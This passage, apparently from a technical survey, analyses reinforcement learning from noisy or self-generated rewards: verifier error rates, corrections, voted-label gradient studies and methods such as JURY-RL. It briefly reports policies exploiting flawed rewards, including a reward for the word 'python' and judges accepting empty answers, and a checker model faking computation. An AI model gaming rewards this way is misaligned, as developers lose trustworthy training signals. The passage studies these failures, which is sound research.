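Voted labels can improve a model for hundreds of steps before the collapse described in the previous section, even though many of them are wrong. Random errors mostly weaken training, but errors that favour the same kind of response on every problem can change what the model learns.

### How random errors weaken a reward

Suppose a judge accepts a wrong solution with probability $a$ (its false-positive rate) and rejects a correct one with probability $b$ (its false-negative rate). Let $r$ be the true reward, 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward the judge gives. A correct solution then earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, combine the two cases:

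$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r]=(1-b)\,r+a\,(1-r)=a+(1-a-b)\,r.$$

With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.2$, a correct solution earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to 0.7. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant $a$ and leaves only the factor $1-a-b$. Training still favours correct solutions as long as $a+b$ is below 1. If the sum is 1, the judge accepts correct and wrong solutions equally often, so the reward carries no information about correctness. Above 1, training favours wrong solutions.

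The formula assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the solution is correct, not on its wording, format or subject.

Some models can tolerate a great deal of random noise. In one experiment that *Checking the Checkers* summarises, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%. The formula still leaves a positive factor of 0.4 at that rate, so the average reward doesn't determine the outcome for every model.

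### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows $a$ and $b$, solving the formula for $r$ gives what Cai and colleagues call the backward correction:

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-a}{1-a-b}.$$

With the rates above, an accepted solution receives a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14, so the average reward is exactly 1 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones. If $a+b$ is close to 1, the denominator is tiny, and a single mistaken verdict produces a very large reward.

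The forward correction needs only $b$, the rate at which correct solutions are rejected. It multiplies the gradient of each accepted solution by $b$ and that of each rejected one by $b-1$, here +0.2 and −0.8. Correct solutions are accepted 80% of the time, so their average multiplier is $0.8\times0.2-0.2\times0.8=0$. Wrong solutions are accepted 10% of the time, which gives an average of $0.1\times0.2-0.9\times0.8=-0.7$. The update therefore makes wrong solutions less probable. Since probabilities add up to 1, this moves the policy in the same average direction as making correct solutions more probable.

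Cai and colleagues estimated $b$ during training by using a small judge, TinyV, to recheck about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. They multiplied the number of overturned rejections by ten to estimate the total number of false negatives. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Language-model judge | Rules | Rules with rechecks | Rechecks and forward correction |
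|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 27.0 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 49.6 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 8.7 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 29.6 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction gained between 1.4 and 2.4 points over rules alone. It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from correcting for errors. Cai and colleagues point out that the backward correction only shifts and rescales the judge's reward. GRPO undoes both changes when it subtracts the group mean and divides by the group's standard deviation, so a corrected run would be identical to an uncorrected one. They therefore left out the division.

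With the default settings, the backward correction subtracts the average corrected reward of the other solutions in the group. Apart from a scaling factor, this is equivalent to applying RLOO, the method Shafayat and colleagues used, to the uncorrected reward. The forward correction also changes more than the treatment of errors. When the checker rejects a whole group, the model learns nothing from it under ordinary GRPO, but the forward correction makes every solution in the group less probable. A run with these changes and no estimate of the error rates would show what the estimate adds, but Cai and colleagues compare their methods only with ordinary GRPO.

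### Error counts on 500 problems

Cai and colleagues also counted grading errors on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions to the 500 problems in MATH-500. The rule-based checker made 52 false negatives and no false positives. A language-model judge made 81 false negatives and 168 false positives. For example, the rules rejected 0.028672 because the reference answer was written as the equal fraction 448/15625, and the judge accepted an empty answer box when the correct answer was −50.

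The paper reports these counts as shares of all 500 solutions: 10.4% false negatives for the rules, and 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives for the judge. The rates $a$ and $b$ in the formula have different denominators, since false positives are a share of wrong solutions and false negatives are a share of correct ones. Using the published percentages as $a$ and $b$ would give $1-a-b=0.50$, which would make the judge look usable. The actual value depends on how many solutions were correct.

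| Correct solutions out of 500 | $a$ | $b$ | $1-a-b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 168/300 = 56% | 81/200 = 41% | 0.035 |
| 250 | 168/250 = 67% | 81/250 = 32% | 0.004 |
| 300 | 168/200 = 84% | 81/300 = 27% | −0.11 |

The result would be at most about 0.035 however many solutions were correct, so this judge barely distinguished correct solutions from wrong ones. That fits the weak results of training on a language-model judge, though both Qwen2.5-Math models still improved. The judge may have been more accurate on the training problems, or these models may have improved for reasons unrelated to correctness, as Qwen models sometimes do.

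The poor result may be weak evidence about equivalence judges. Cai and colleagues say their language-model checker receives the problem and the solution, and they mention no reference answer. A model without one has to work out for itself whether the solution is right.

### Errors within a group go together

Random errors partly cancel when training averages over many independent verdicts, but verdicts on the same problem are not independent. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight solutions by Qwen2.5-1.5B. Within a group, the errors of a rule-based checker had a correlation of 0.53. With that much correlation, eight solutions provide about as much averaging as

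$$\frac{8}{1+7\times0.53}\approx1.7$$

independent ones. The correlation was near zero for answers with units, but between 0.47 and 0.69 for fractions, intervals and square roots. Some of it may simply reflect differences in difficulty between problems, which Xin did not separate from the effect of answer format.

A wrong voted label is an extreme case because it affects every comparison in the group, so the resulting errors can only cancel against errors on other problems.

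Corrections based on average error rates don't help much when the wrong labels come from the model's own mistakes. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the forward correction failed on such labels even when researchers supplied the true error rates. These labels lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong.

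### Comparing voted and gold labels on the same responses

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) tested directly whether wrong votes cancel across problems. Every response has a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would make that response more probable. An update adds up these gradients, each multiplied by the response's advantage. The researchers stored a compressed gradient for each response, then computed the update from the same responses with gold labels and with voted labels, so only the labels could cause a difference.

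They compared updates by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. But even two gold updates computed from different problems don't point the same way, because each problem also pulls the model in a direction of its own. A comparison with 1 would therefore be too strict. The researchers split the problems at random into two halves and calculated three cosines across the halves:

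- $X$ compares the voted update from one half with the gold update from the other.
- $Y$ compares the two gold updates, and gives the ceiling for agreement between halves.
- $Z$ compares the two voted updates.

If $X$ is as high as $Y$, voted labels agree with gold labels as well as gold labels agree with themselves. The researchers then estimated the cosine for an unlimited number of problems:

$$c_\infty=\frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}.$$

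For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, $X$ is 0.834, $Y$ is 0.842 and $Z$ is 0.831, which gives about 1.00. The researchers made the same comparison for five models before any training.

| Model | Problems | Gold with gold | Voted with gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 636 | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 164 | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
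| Qwen2.5-7B | 151 | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 247 | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 208 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

A true cosine can't exceed 1, but sampling error can push an estimate above it. The result is precise only for the smallest Qwen model. The interval for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct extends down to 0.921, which corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees.

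The comparison also leaves out some of the cases where voting seems most dangerous, because a problem has no gold update to compare with if all responses to it are wrong. The main analysis of Qwen3-4B-Base therefore covers 164 of 256 problems. Including the rest gave a corrected cosine of 0.985, still compatible with 1, but the part of the voted update at right angles to the gold update grew from 0.43 to 0.75 of the gold update's length. These problems add a lot of noise to a single update, even if the noise has no consistent direction.

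### Shrinkage and misdirection

The agreement is surprising because many of the labels were wrong. When Qwen3-4B-Base began training, its majority answer was correct on only 34% of the problems. But a wrong label can still produce correct rewards. If none of 16 solutions is correct and four share the most common answer, the other 12 get a reward of 0, as they would with a gold label. In another experiment described in *Checking the Checkers*, only 37% of majority labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were.

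Each problem also has little influence on its own outcome. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The rest came from the other problems in the batch, which change the same parameters. Wilson and colleagues examined 76 problems with a wrong majority answer in the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base. The update from voted labels still raised the expected gold reward on 82% of them.

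To describe what wrong labels do to a whole batch, the researchers divided the voted update into two parts:

$$G_{\text{voted}}=(1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}}+E_\perp.$$

The number $\beta$ is the shrinkage, the share of the gold update that is lost when training uses voted labels, and its effect is like that of a smaller learning rate. The vector $E_\perp$ is the misdirection, which is at right angles to the gold update and moves the model in a direction that training on gold labels would not.

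Misdirection depends on how the errors from different problems add up. Arrows pointing in unrelated directions partly cancel, so the length of their sum grows only with the square root of their number. Arrows with a common direction eventually grow in proportion to their number. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the $B$ problems in a batch have wrong labels, the length $R$ of the misdirection relative to the gold update is given by

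$$R^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

Here $s_e$ is the typical size of one problem's error, and $s_g$ is the typical size of its gold gradient. The errors of different problems have average alignment $\rho_e$, and their gold gradients have average alignment $\rho_g$. The table shows the results for an invented case in which 30% of labels are wrong, $s_e = s_g$ and $\rho_g = 0.02$.

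| Problems per batch | $R$ if errors are unrelated ($\rho_e=0$) | $R$ if errors are aligned ($\rho_e=0.04$) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 1,024 | 0.12 | 0.43 |

Larger batches steadily remove unrelated errors. With aligned errors, $R$ never falls below 0.42, however large the batch.

For Qwen3-4B-Base, the gold gradients had an average alignment of 0.022 on problems where the majority answer was correct and 0.007 on the others. The errors from voting had an alignment of 0.0004 or less, about the same as a random reward. As more problems went into a batch, the summed errors grew like a random walk, while the gold signal grew much faster.

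### Random flips and a shared rule

In the decisive control, Wilson and colleagues kept the error rate the same and changed only which rewards were wrong. They reversed some of the gold rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base's responses, choosing the responses at random in one version. In the other, they rejected the longest correct responses and accepted the shortest wrong ones, which favours short responses on every problem.

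| Wrong rewards, approximate share | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

At a 20% error rate, random flips leave the direction unchanged, while the length rule turns it by about 73 degrees. At 30%, the length rule moves the model slightly away from the gold direction. The 1.036 estimate has no interval because it was unstable with random flips at that rate. All five models showed the same contrast between random and shared errors.

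The result for random flips matches the noisy-reward formula. If $a=b=0.2$, the errors shrink the average update to 60% of the gold update without changing its direction. The length rule breaks the formula's assumption because it makes the chance of an error depend on the response's length.

For the same model, majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of responses, with a corrected cosine of 0.997. Using the answer of one randomly chosen response as the label gave the wrong reward to 18.9%, with a cosine of 0.961. Random choice favours common answers on every problem, including those where the majority is right, so its errors have more in common.

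### What happened during training

Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on DeepScaleR for 26 steps, once with voted labels and once with gold. Both runs used the same problems in the same order, with 256 problems per step and 16 responses per problem. At step 20 of the run with voted labels, the voted update delivered 98% of the gold update and pointed about 14 degrees away from it. On a fixed set of problems, misdirection had fallen from 0.48 at the start to 0.24. Step 10 was an unexplained exception, where even the gold updates agreed poorly with each other.

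The model also improved on problems it had not trained on. Its majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of the hardest problems in MATH-500, and by step 20 it was correct on 13 of them, or 20%. Drawing new samples from the same model would have changed only about 7%. Training on the vote for one problem can therefore help with another, so an explanation that considers each problem separately is incomplete.

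One run still produced a better model than the other. The table shows majority-vote accuracy over 64 samples on all of MATH-500 after 20 steps, and the improvement in single-sample accuracy.

| Labels | Majority accuracy before | Majority accuracy after | Gain for a single sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted | 0.747 | 0.772 | +0.237 |
| Gold | 0.747 | 0.845 | +0.262 |

Voted labels produced about 90% of the gold-label gain in single-sample accuracy, but only about a quarter of the gain in majority accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the model giving its existing majority answer more often, which is the sharpening that He and colleagues described. A smaller part came from learning that changed the majority answers.

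Agreement at each step did not guarantee agreement over the whole run, perhaps because small errors accumulated. The errors from steps 3 to 11 had an average cosine of 0.030 between steps, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for gold gradients. The total error grew roughly as the number of steps to the power of 0.594, slightly faster than a random walk with steps of the same sizes, which gave an exponent of 0.540.

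Larger batches may not close the gap between voted and gold labels. With 512 problems per step, voted labels still led to lower majority accuracy at step 10 than gold labels (0.545 against 0.582), though the difference could be due to chance.

The labels also had to stay up to date. At step 20, the majority answer was correct on 33% of problems when the original model supplied the labels and on 35% when the current model did. But the original model's labels produced only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for the current model's. Shafayat and colleagues had found that fixed labels made training more stable, so a developer may have to accept somewhat slower training for that stability.

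There are other reasons to be cautious about the training results. They come from a single Qwen model, with two runs for each type of label. The researchers also measured raw gradients, whereas the optimiser used in training rescales each parameter's gradient separately.

### Why the same reward can still collapse later

These results are compatible with the collapses in longer runs, because Wilson and colleagues stopped early, after 26 steps and about 6,700 problems. On DAPO, accuracy under self-rewarded training peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 problems and then fell. The settings differ too much for an exact comparison, but the absence of a collapse in a run this short is little evidence about what would have happened next. In the run with voted labels, the model's output became much more random after step 15, and the researchers did not investigate why.

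The measured errors were probably too small to cause a collapse by themselves. If errors from different steps kept an average cosine of 0.03, their common part would begin to dominate after about 33 steps. Given the sizes measured during the run, the accumulated error would then level off at less than a fifth of the accumulated gold signal. Accuracy would fall almost to zero only if the errors became more alike as training continued.

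The feedback between problems that Ye and colleagues describe could have this effect. Once the wrong labels all favour the same answer, a larger batch no longer cancels them out. This explanation combines two separate pieces of research, and nobody has yet measured how closely the errors align while a run collapses.

In one majority-vote run described in *Checking the Checkers*, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps while the measured reward kept rising.

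Small batches may add to the problem. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the common gold signal becomes larger than the differences between problems once a batch has 37 to 66 problems, depending on the model. Self-rewarded training used only 16, so its individual updates were probably noisier than those in the 256-problem experiment, though unrelated errors can still cancel over many steps.

### Judges whose errors follow a pattern

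Wilson and colleagues measured votes, artificial flips and several other rewards, but no equivalence judge. What their results imply for judges is an inference. It has some support from the mathematics of Cai and colleagues, who show what remains when errors depend on more than correctness. If $G$ is a response's gradient, the average update before centring is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\,G]=(1-a-b)\,\mathbb{E}[r\,G]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde r,G\mid r)\big].$$

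The covariance term is zero if errors are random, but not if the judge favours some correct solutions over other correct ones, or some wrong ones over other wrong ones, because of a feature the policy can change. Knowing $a$ and $b$ does not remove this term, because the backward correction rescales the whole update without changing its direction. With the length rule at a 20% error rate, the cosine would still be 0.287 after correction.

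Cai and colleagues tested their corrections on one kind of patterned error. They raised the false-negative rate from 5% to 45% for answers in certain formats and set the false-positive rate at 20%. Uncorrected training lowered the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. Corrections based on average error rates can't remove the pattern, so much of the gain probably came from the other changes to GRPO. The policy could also avoid most false negatives by switching to a different format, without necessarily getting worse at mathematics.

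A judge that accepts empty responses on any problem is more dangerous, because its errors all reward the same behaviour. One example is the training run in which Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge began to accept answers without mathematical content. When a judge instead overrules a reference because of a particular fact it has memorised, the error is limited to one question. Such errors might cancel out across a varied batch, but this has not been tested.

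A shared error also has to be easy to trigger before it changes what the policy learns. In controlled arithmetic tasks summarised in *Checking the Checkers*, a reward that accepted any response containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

Alignment between errors does not by itself predict how far they will turn an update. Wilson and colleagues tested a learned reward model, which scores responses without a reference answer. Its errors were at least as aligned as those from the length rule, but its corrected cosine was 0.982. Errors do much less damage when they are small compared with the gold signal or point partly along it. A developer could check how far a particular equivalence judge's errors turn the update by repeating the comparison on problems with trusted answers, scoring the same responses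 once with the judge's verdicts and once with the correct rewards.

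## Testing the most common answer before rewarding it

Outcome masking and noise correction change how a policy learns from a wrong label, but they do not correct the label. Developers can instead look for evidence about the majority answer before they reward it. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) selects a candidate answer by majority vote, then uses Lean, a proof assistant, to determine whether to reward it. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

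1. The policy writes eight solutions to a problem, and a program finds the most common final answer.
2. A language model translates the problem and this answer into a theorem in Lean's language.
3. A second model checks whether the theorem means the same as the original problem.
4. A third model tries to prove the theorem.
5. If Lean accepts a proof, the solutions with that answer receive a reward of 1 and the others 0. If it accepts none, a fallback reward applies.

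The procedure sends only one answer per problem to Lean, which limits the computation needed. It can overrule the majority, whereas the hybrid of rules and a judge could only restore rejected answers.

### From a question to a theorem

The translator, Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B, writes up to eight versions of the theorem. QwQ-32B selects one that it judges faithful, and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B attempts a proof up to 16 times.

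One problem asks for the largest value of $xy(72-3x-4y)$ when $x$ and $y$ are positive and $3x+4y<72$. The proposed answer is 1152. The Lean theorem is that 1152 is the least upper bound of the values the expression can take. The proof shows that $x=8$ and $y=6$ give exactly 1152, then uses an inequality to rule out anything larger. A language-model judge got the problem wrong because it assumed that $x$ and $y$ were equal.

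Lean checks only the theorem it receives. Suppose the translator omits the condition that $x$ and $y$ are positive. Large negative values can then make the expression arbitrarily large. By convention, Lean's mathematics library assigns a set with no upper bound a least upper bound of 0. The prover could therefore prove the wrong answer, 0, and could never prove 1152.

When the translator produces no usable theorem, the pipeline uses the fallback instead of giving a false reward, which is why Chen and colleagues call translation failures conservative. But an unfaithful theorem can still have a proof, and then a wrong answer can be rewarded. On two outside test sets, only 80% and 82% of the translations that QwQ-32B accepted were faithful. Over the training problems, the whole pipeline had 84.5% precision and 88.0% recall, so about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong, even though Lean's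 own check is sound. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judging answers without a reference, had 75.9% precision and 96.1% recall.

Translation also fails more often on harder problems. The translator succeeded on 97.1% of miniF2F, a standard set of problems for formal provers, but on 74.2% of Putnam competition problems and 66.7% of AIME 2025 problems.

In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, the pipeline accepted more majority answers than were correct. The last two rows of the table are estimates that assume the same precision and recall throughout the run.

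| Share of problems | Start of training | Checkpoint 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer correct | 50.9% | 67.9% |
| Majority answer accepted | 53.0% | 70.7% |
| Accepted but wrong | about 8% | about 11% |
| Rejected but correct | about 6% | about 8% |

Plain voting would have rewarded a wrong answer on 49% of problems at the start and 32% at checkpoint 400. Verification reduced these rates to about 8% and 11%. It removed most of the wrong labels at both points, but a smaller proportion at checkpoint 400.

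### When no proof arrives

A missing proof does not show that an answer is wrong, because the prover may have failed to find one. GRPO would get no training signal from the problem if every solution received zero, and the proof requirement would have no effect if the majority answer were rewarded anyway. Chen and colleagues instead use a fallback called ResZero.

Let $\alpha$ be the majority answer's share of the solutions. For each minority solution $i$, let $z_i$ be the share of the other minority solutions that give the same answer, and let $\bar z$ be the average of these values. With a small constant $c$, set to 0.01 in the experiments, the rewards are

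$$r_i=\begin{cases}-c\alpha+c\alpha^2 & \text{for a majority solution,}\\ \alpha(z_i-\bar z)+c\alpha^2 & \text{for a minority solution.}\end{cases}$$

The rewards in a group add up to zero. If eight solutions split 4, 3 and 1 among three answers, the reward is −0.0025 for each solution with the majority answer, +0.086 for each with the runner-up and −0.248 for the one with the remaining answer. GRPO divides these by their standard deviation, which gives advantages of about −0.02, +0.84 and −2.42. ResZero is meant to penalise the unproved majority, but here it barely does so and mainly promotes the runner-up, which has no evidence in its favour except its popularity among the minority.

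The majority gets a strong penalty if all the minority solutions agree. Then $z_i-\bar z$ is zero and only the terms with $c$ remain. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels $c$, so the size of $c$ has no effect. With a split of 5 to 3, each majority solution gets −0.77 and each minority solution gets +1.29. A plain vote would give the same values with opposite signs. This reversal does harm if the majority answer was correct but the prover failed. By the estimates above, the majority was correct in about 13% of fallback cases at the start and 28% at checkpoint 400.

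If all eight solutions share a wrong answer and no proof is found, every reward is zero, so training on that problem neither reinforces the policy's mistake nor corrects it.

Testing more than one answer would rarely help. In 78% to 85% of the problems with a wrong majority answer, none of the solutions was correct, so runs that tested the top two or three answers reached about the same accuracy as runs that tested only the most common one.

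### Results against votes, a judge and gold labels

Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems and averaged their scores over nine benchmarks in mathematics, programming and general tasks. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was the judge in this comparison and had no reference answer.

| Model | Before training | Gold labels | Majority vote | Judge | JURY-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 35.6 | 32.6 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
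| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 30.9 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 41.6 | 43.9 |

The method beats plain voting on all three models and comes close to gold labels. *JURY-RL* (ICML 2026) claims in its abstract that the method matches gold labels when a model has one attempt at each problem. For Qwen2.5-7B, that depends on which benchmarks are included. On the five mathematics benchmarks, the model averages 48.4 with gold labels, 46.9 with JURY-RL and 43.1 with majority voting. JURY-RL makes up the difference from gold labels mostly on a test of general knowledge.

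The scores before training, with gold labels and with majority labels are the same as in the outcome-masking experiments. In those experiments, masking came within 0.7 points of JURY-RL on every model, without using a prover. Most of JURY-RL's benefit may therefore come from avoiding collapse, which does not require a proof.

JURY-RL has a clearer advantage when a model can make several attempts. After JURY-RL training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved an average of 59.4% of mathematics problems at least once, compared with 55.4% after training on gold labels. For the other two models, the advantage over gold labels was 3.0 and 1.6 points. The fallback may explain this, since it helps preserve less common answers.

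The evidence for ResZero itself is weaker. The researchers tried other rewards for problems without a proof.

| Reward when there is no proof | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResZero | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Zero for every solution | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Reward for the majority answer | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |

The last version rewards the majority answer whether or not Lean accepts a proof. By the paper's definitions, it is identical to plain majority voting, yet on Qwen2.5-7B it scored 7.3 points lower than the plain-voting run. Chance or a different choice of checkpoint could explain the gap, and ResZero's lead over zero rewards is much smaller, at 0.7 to 1.9 points.

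Verification is slow at first. A training step took about 100 seconds with gold labels. Checking 128 new question-answer pairs with Lean added about 200 seconds, and the judge added 80 seconds. The system stores its verdicts, so verification takes less time as the policy repeats answers. Allowing fewer proof attempts would also save time. Recall was about 30% with one attempt and nearly 90% with 16, but the policies reached similar accuracy.

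The method applies to problems that a model can state exactly in Lean. These include many mathematics problems, but not questions about history or how to interpret an experiment.

### Running code to weight the vote

Running a program takes less work than writing a formal proof, and it works for many problems that ask for a number. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) uses programs to check every solution before the vote. A small language model reads the problem and the solution and writes a Python program that recomputes the answer. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, the solution counts as verified.

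A verified solution gets $\omega$ votes and every other solution gets one. The reward then goes to all solutions that match the winning answer, including unverified ones. Among the weights tested, $\omega=5$ gave the largest gain.

Suppose ten solutions share a wrong answer, four have the right one, and each solution that passes the check counts as five votes instead of one. If one wrong and three right solutions pass, the wrong answer gets 9 + 5 = 14 votes and the right one gets 1 + 15 = 16, so verification corrects the label. If a second wrong solution passes, the wrong answer wins 18 to 16. Even with this weighting, a right answer that appears once can get at most five votes, so it can't beat a wrong answer that appears six times.

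Liao and colleagues found that majority answers were wrong much more often on harder problems. The first two columns below give the rates from their test of voting over 16 solutions, apparently generated by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before training. The last column gives the share of labels that verification changed in their training experiments.

| Benchmark | Plain majority wrong | Tool-verified majority wrong | Labels changed in training |
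|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.9% |
| AMC | 50.6% | 48.5% | 10.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 80.8% | 79.2% | 5.4% |

Verification changed the fewest labels on AIME, where the most were wrong. A change may also replace one wrong answer with another, or a right answer with a wrong one. In the test before training, verification reduced the share of majority answers that were wrong by only 0.5 to 2.1 percentage points. The training experiments used up to four times as many solutions and a changing policy, so verification may have corrected more labels there.

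Even so, the method scored higher than ordinary test-time reinforcement learning in all 15 combinations of five models and three benchmarks. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 20.8% instead of 15.8%. On MATH-500 it reached 74.6% instead of 73.0%, and the standard deviation between runs was more than three points.

Running the code matters. On AIME, accuracy was 18.3% when the same small model checked solutions without running a program. Its checks were still right only about 73% of the time, so the researchers give verified solutions more votes instead of discarding the rest.

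Recomputing the result with a program catches arithmetic slips, but it is less likely to catch a misreading of the problem that the program repeats. The checking model may use the solution as a hint, so a mistake shared by most solutions can easily enter the code too. A checker with 0.5 billion parameters often copied the solution's answer into a print command without computing anything. With that checker, a small Qwen model's average score was 14.3%, compared with 15.7% for plain voting.

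With 64 rollouts per problem, verification increased token use by 61%. With 16 rollouts, it used 60% fewer tokens than plain voting with 64 rollouts and still reached 20.0% on AIME. The comparison includes no plain-voting run with 16 rollouts, so it is unclear how much of the saving depends on verification.

The same idea works outside mathematics if a tool can test the answer. In one kind of logic puzzle, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. A model can translate the statements into constraints for Z3, a program that finds values that satisfy them. Verification raised accuracy on these puzzles from 52.1% to 78.5%, while training on plain votes lowered it to 48.6%.

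### Withholding a label when agreement is weak

Some remedies use no outside check and only try to avoid the least reliable votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that weak majorities are especially harmful in GRPO because of how it scales rewards.

If rewards are 0 or 1 and a share $f$ of the solutions match the voted label, the mean reward is $f$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Each matching solution therefore has an advantage of $(1-f)/\sqrt{f(1-f)} = \sqrt{(1-f)/f}$.

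| Share matching the label, $f$ | Advantage of each matching solution | Total for matching solutions in a group of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.00 | 30 |
| 0.375 | 1.29 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 30 |

A solution that reaches the most common answer gets three times as much weight when that answer has 10% of the votes as when it has 50%. The total weight of these solutions is still smaller at 10% because there are fewer of them, but all of the group's positive signal then comes from a few solutions that may be wrong.

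Yan and colleagues label an answer as correct only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. With 32 solutions, that means at least 12 votes and a lead of at least five. If the top answer had 12 votes and the runner-up had 8, neither would be labelled correct.

The method can still learn from such a problem by labelling some answers as wrong. It does this when an answer has less than 12.5% of the votes and the model's uncertainty while writing the solutions that led to it was at least average. The method measures uncertainty as the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when many continuations seem plausible. The uncertainty condition keeps the method from labelling a rare answer as wrong if the model reached it with confidence, since it might be correct.

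An answer labelled positive gets a reward equal to its share of the votes. An answer labelled negative gets that share minus 0.125, so one with two of 32 votes gets −0.0625. A small extra term favours answers the model reached with less uncertainty.

When no answer qualifies for either label, the rewards differ only in the extra term. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which scales these differences up to the usual size, however small they were. On those problems the policy learns only to prefer confident solutions. This kind of reward eventually damaged models in experiments by He and colleagues.

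With 32 solutions per vote, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3% over five benchmarks when trained with selective labelling and 41.6% with plain voting. Most of the difference comes from Minerva, where training on plain votes broke down and scored 14.5% at best, compared with 41.6% for selective labelling. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was 2.8 points, nearly all of it from the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Qwen2.5-3B gained 1.6 points overall but lost 2.1 on Minerva.

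Selective labelling needs no second model or tool, and it works in any subject where a program can group answers. It can withhold a label when the vote is scattered, but a wrong answer shared by a large majority of solutions easily passes both thresholds. If 28 of 32 solutions agree on a wrong answer, each of them receives a reward of about 0.875 before the small adjustment for uncertainty, while a correct answer with only a few votes may get a negative label.

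Related methods have similar limitations. Yan and colleagues describe RESTRAIN as weighting possible labels softly and penalising low-confidence responses, and Self-Harmony as having the model check its positive labels through self-play.

### Taking the label from a reworded question

A model may give a wrong answer because of the way a question is phrased. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) try to reduce such errors by pairing each training question with a reworded version that should have the same answer. The policy solves both versions several times, and a solution to either version earns a reward if it matches the most common answer to the other.

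Exchanging the labels prevents each version of the question from reinforcing its own majority answer and pushes the policy to answer both alike. It does not make the labels more accurate on average, because it only swaps the same two votes. If the vote on the original question is wrong and the vote on the reworded version is right, solutions to the original get the right label and solutions to the reworded version get the wrong one. If both votes give the same wrong answer, the exchange changes nothing. That happens often, at least on the finance questions in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, where most wrong answers barely changed with the wording.

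A second version of the method leaves the questions alone and takes the labels from a teacher, a slowly changing copy of the policy. After each step, the teacher's parameters become

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}}\leftarrow a\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+(1-a)\,\theta_{\text{policy}},$$

where $a$ is between 0 and 1 and grows during training, so the teacher changes more and more slowly. This is a compromise between a new vote by the policy at every step and the fixed labels that Shafayat and colleagues tested. A sudden change in the policy takes time to affect the labels, but the teacher starts with the policy's misconceptions.

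The table gives results for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on MATH.

| Benchmark | Gold labels | Majority vote | Reworded questions | Slow teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
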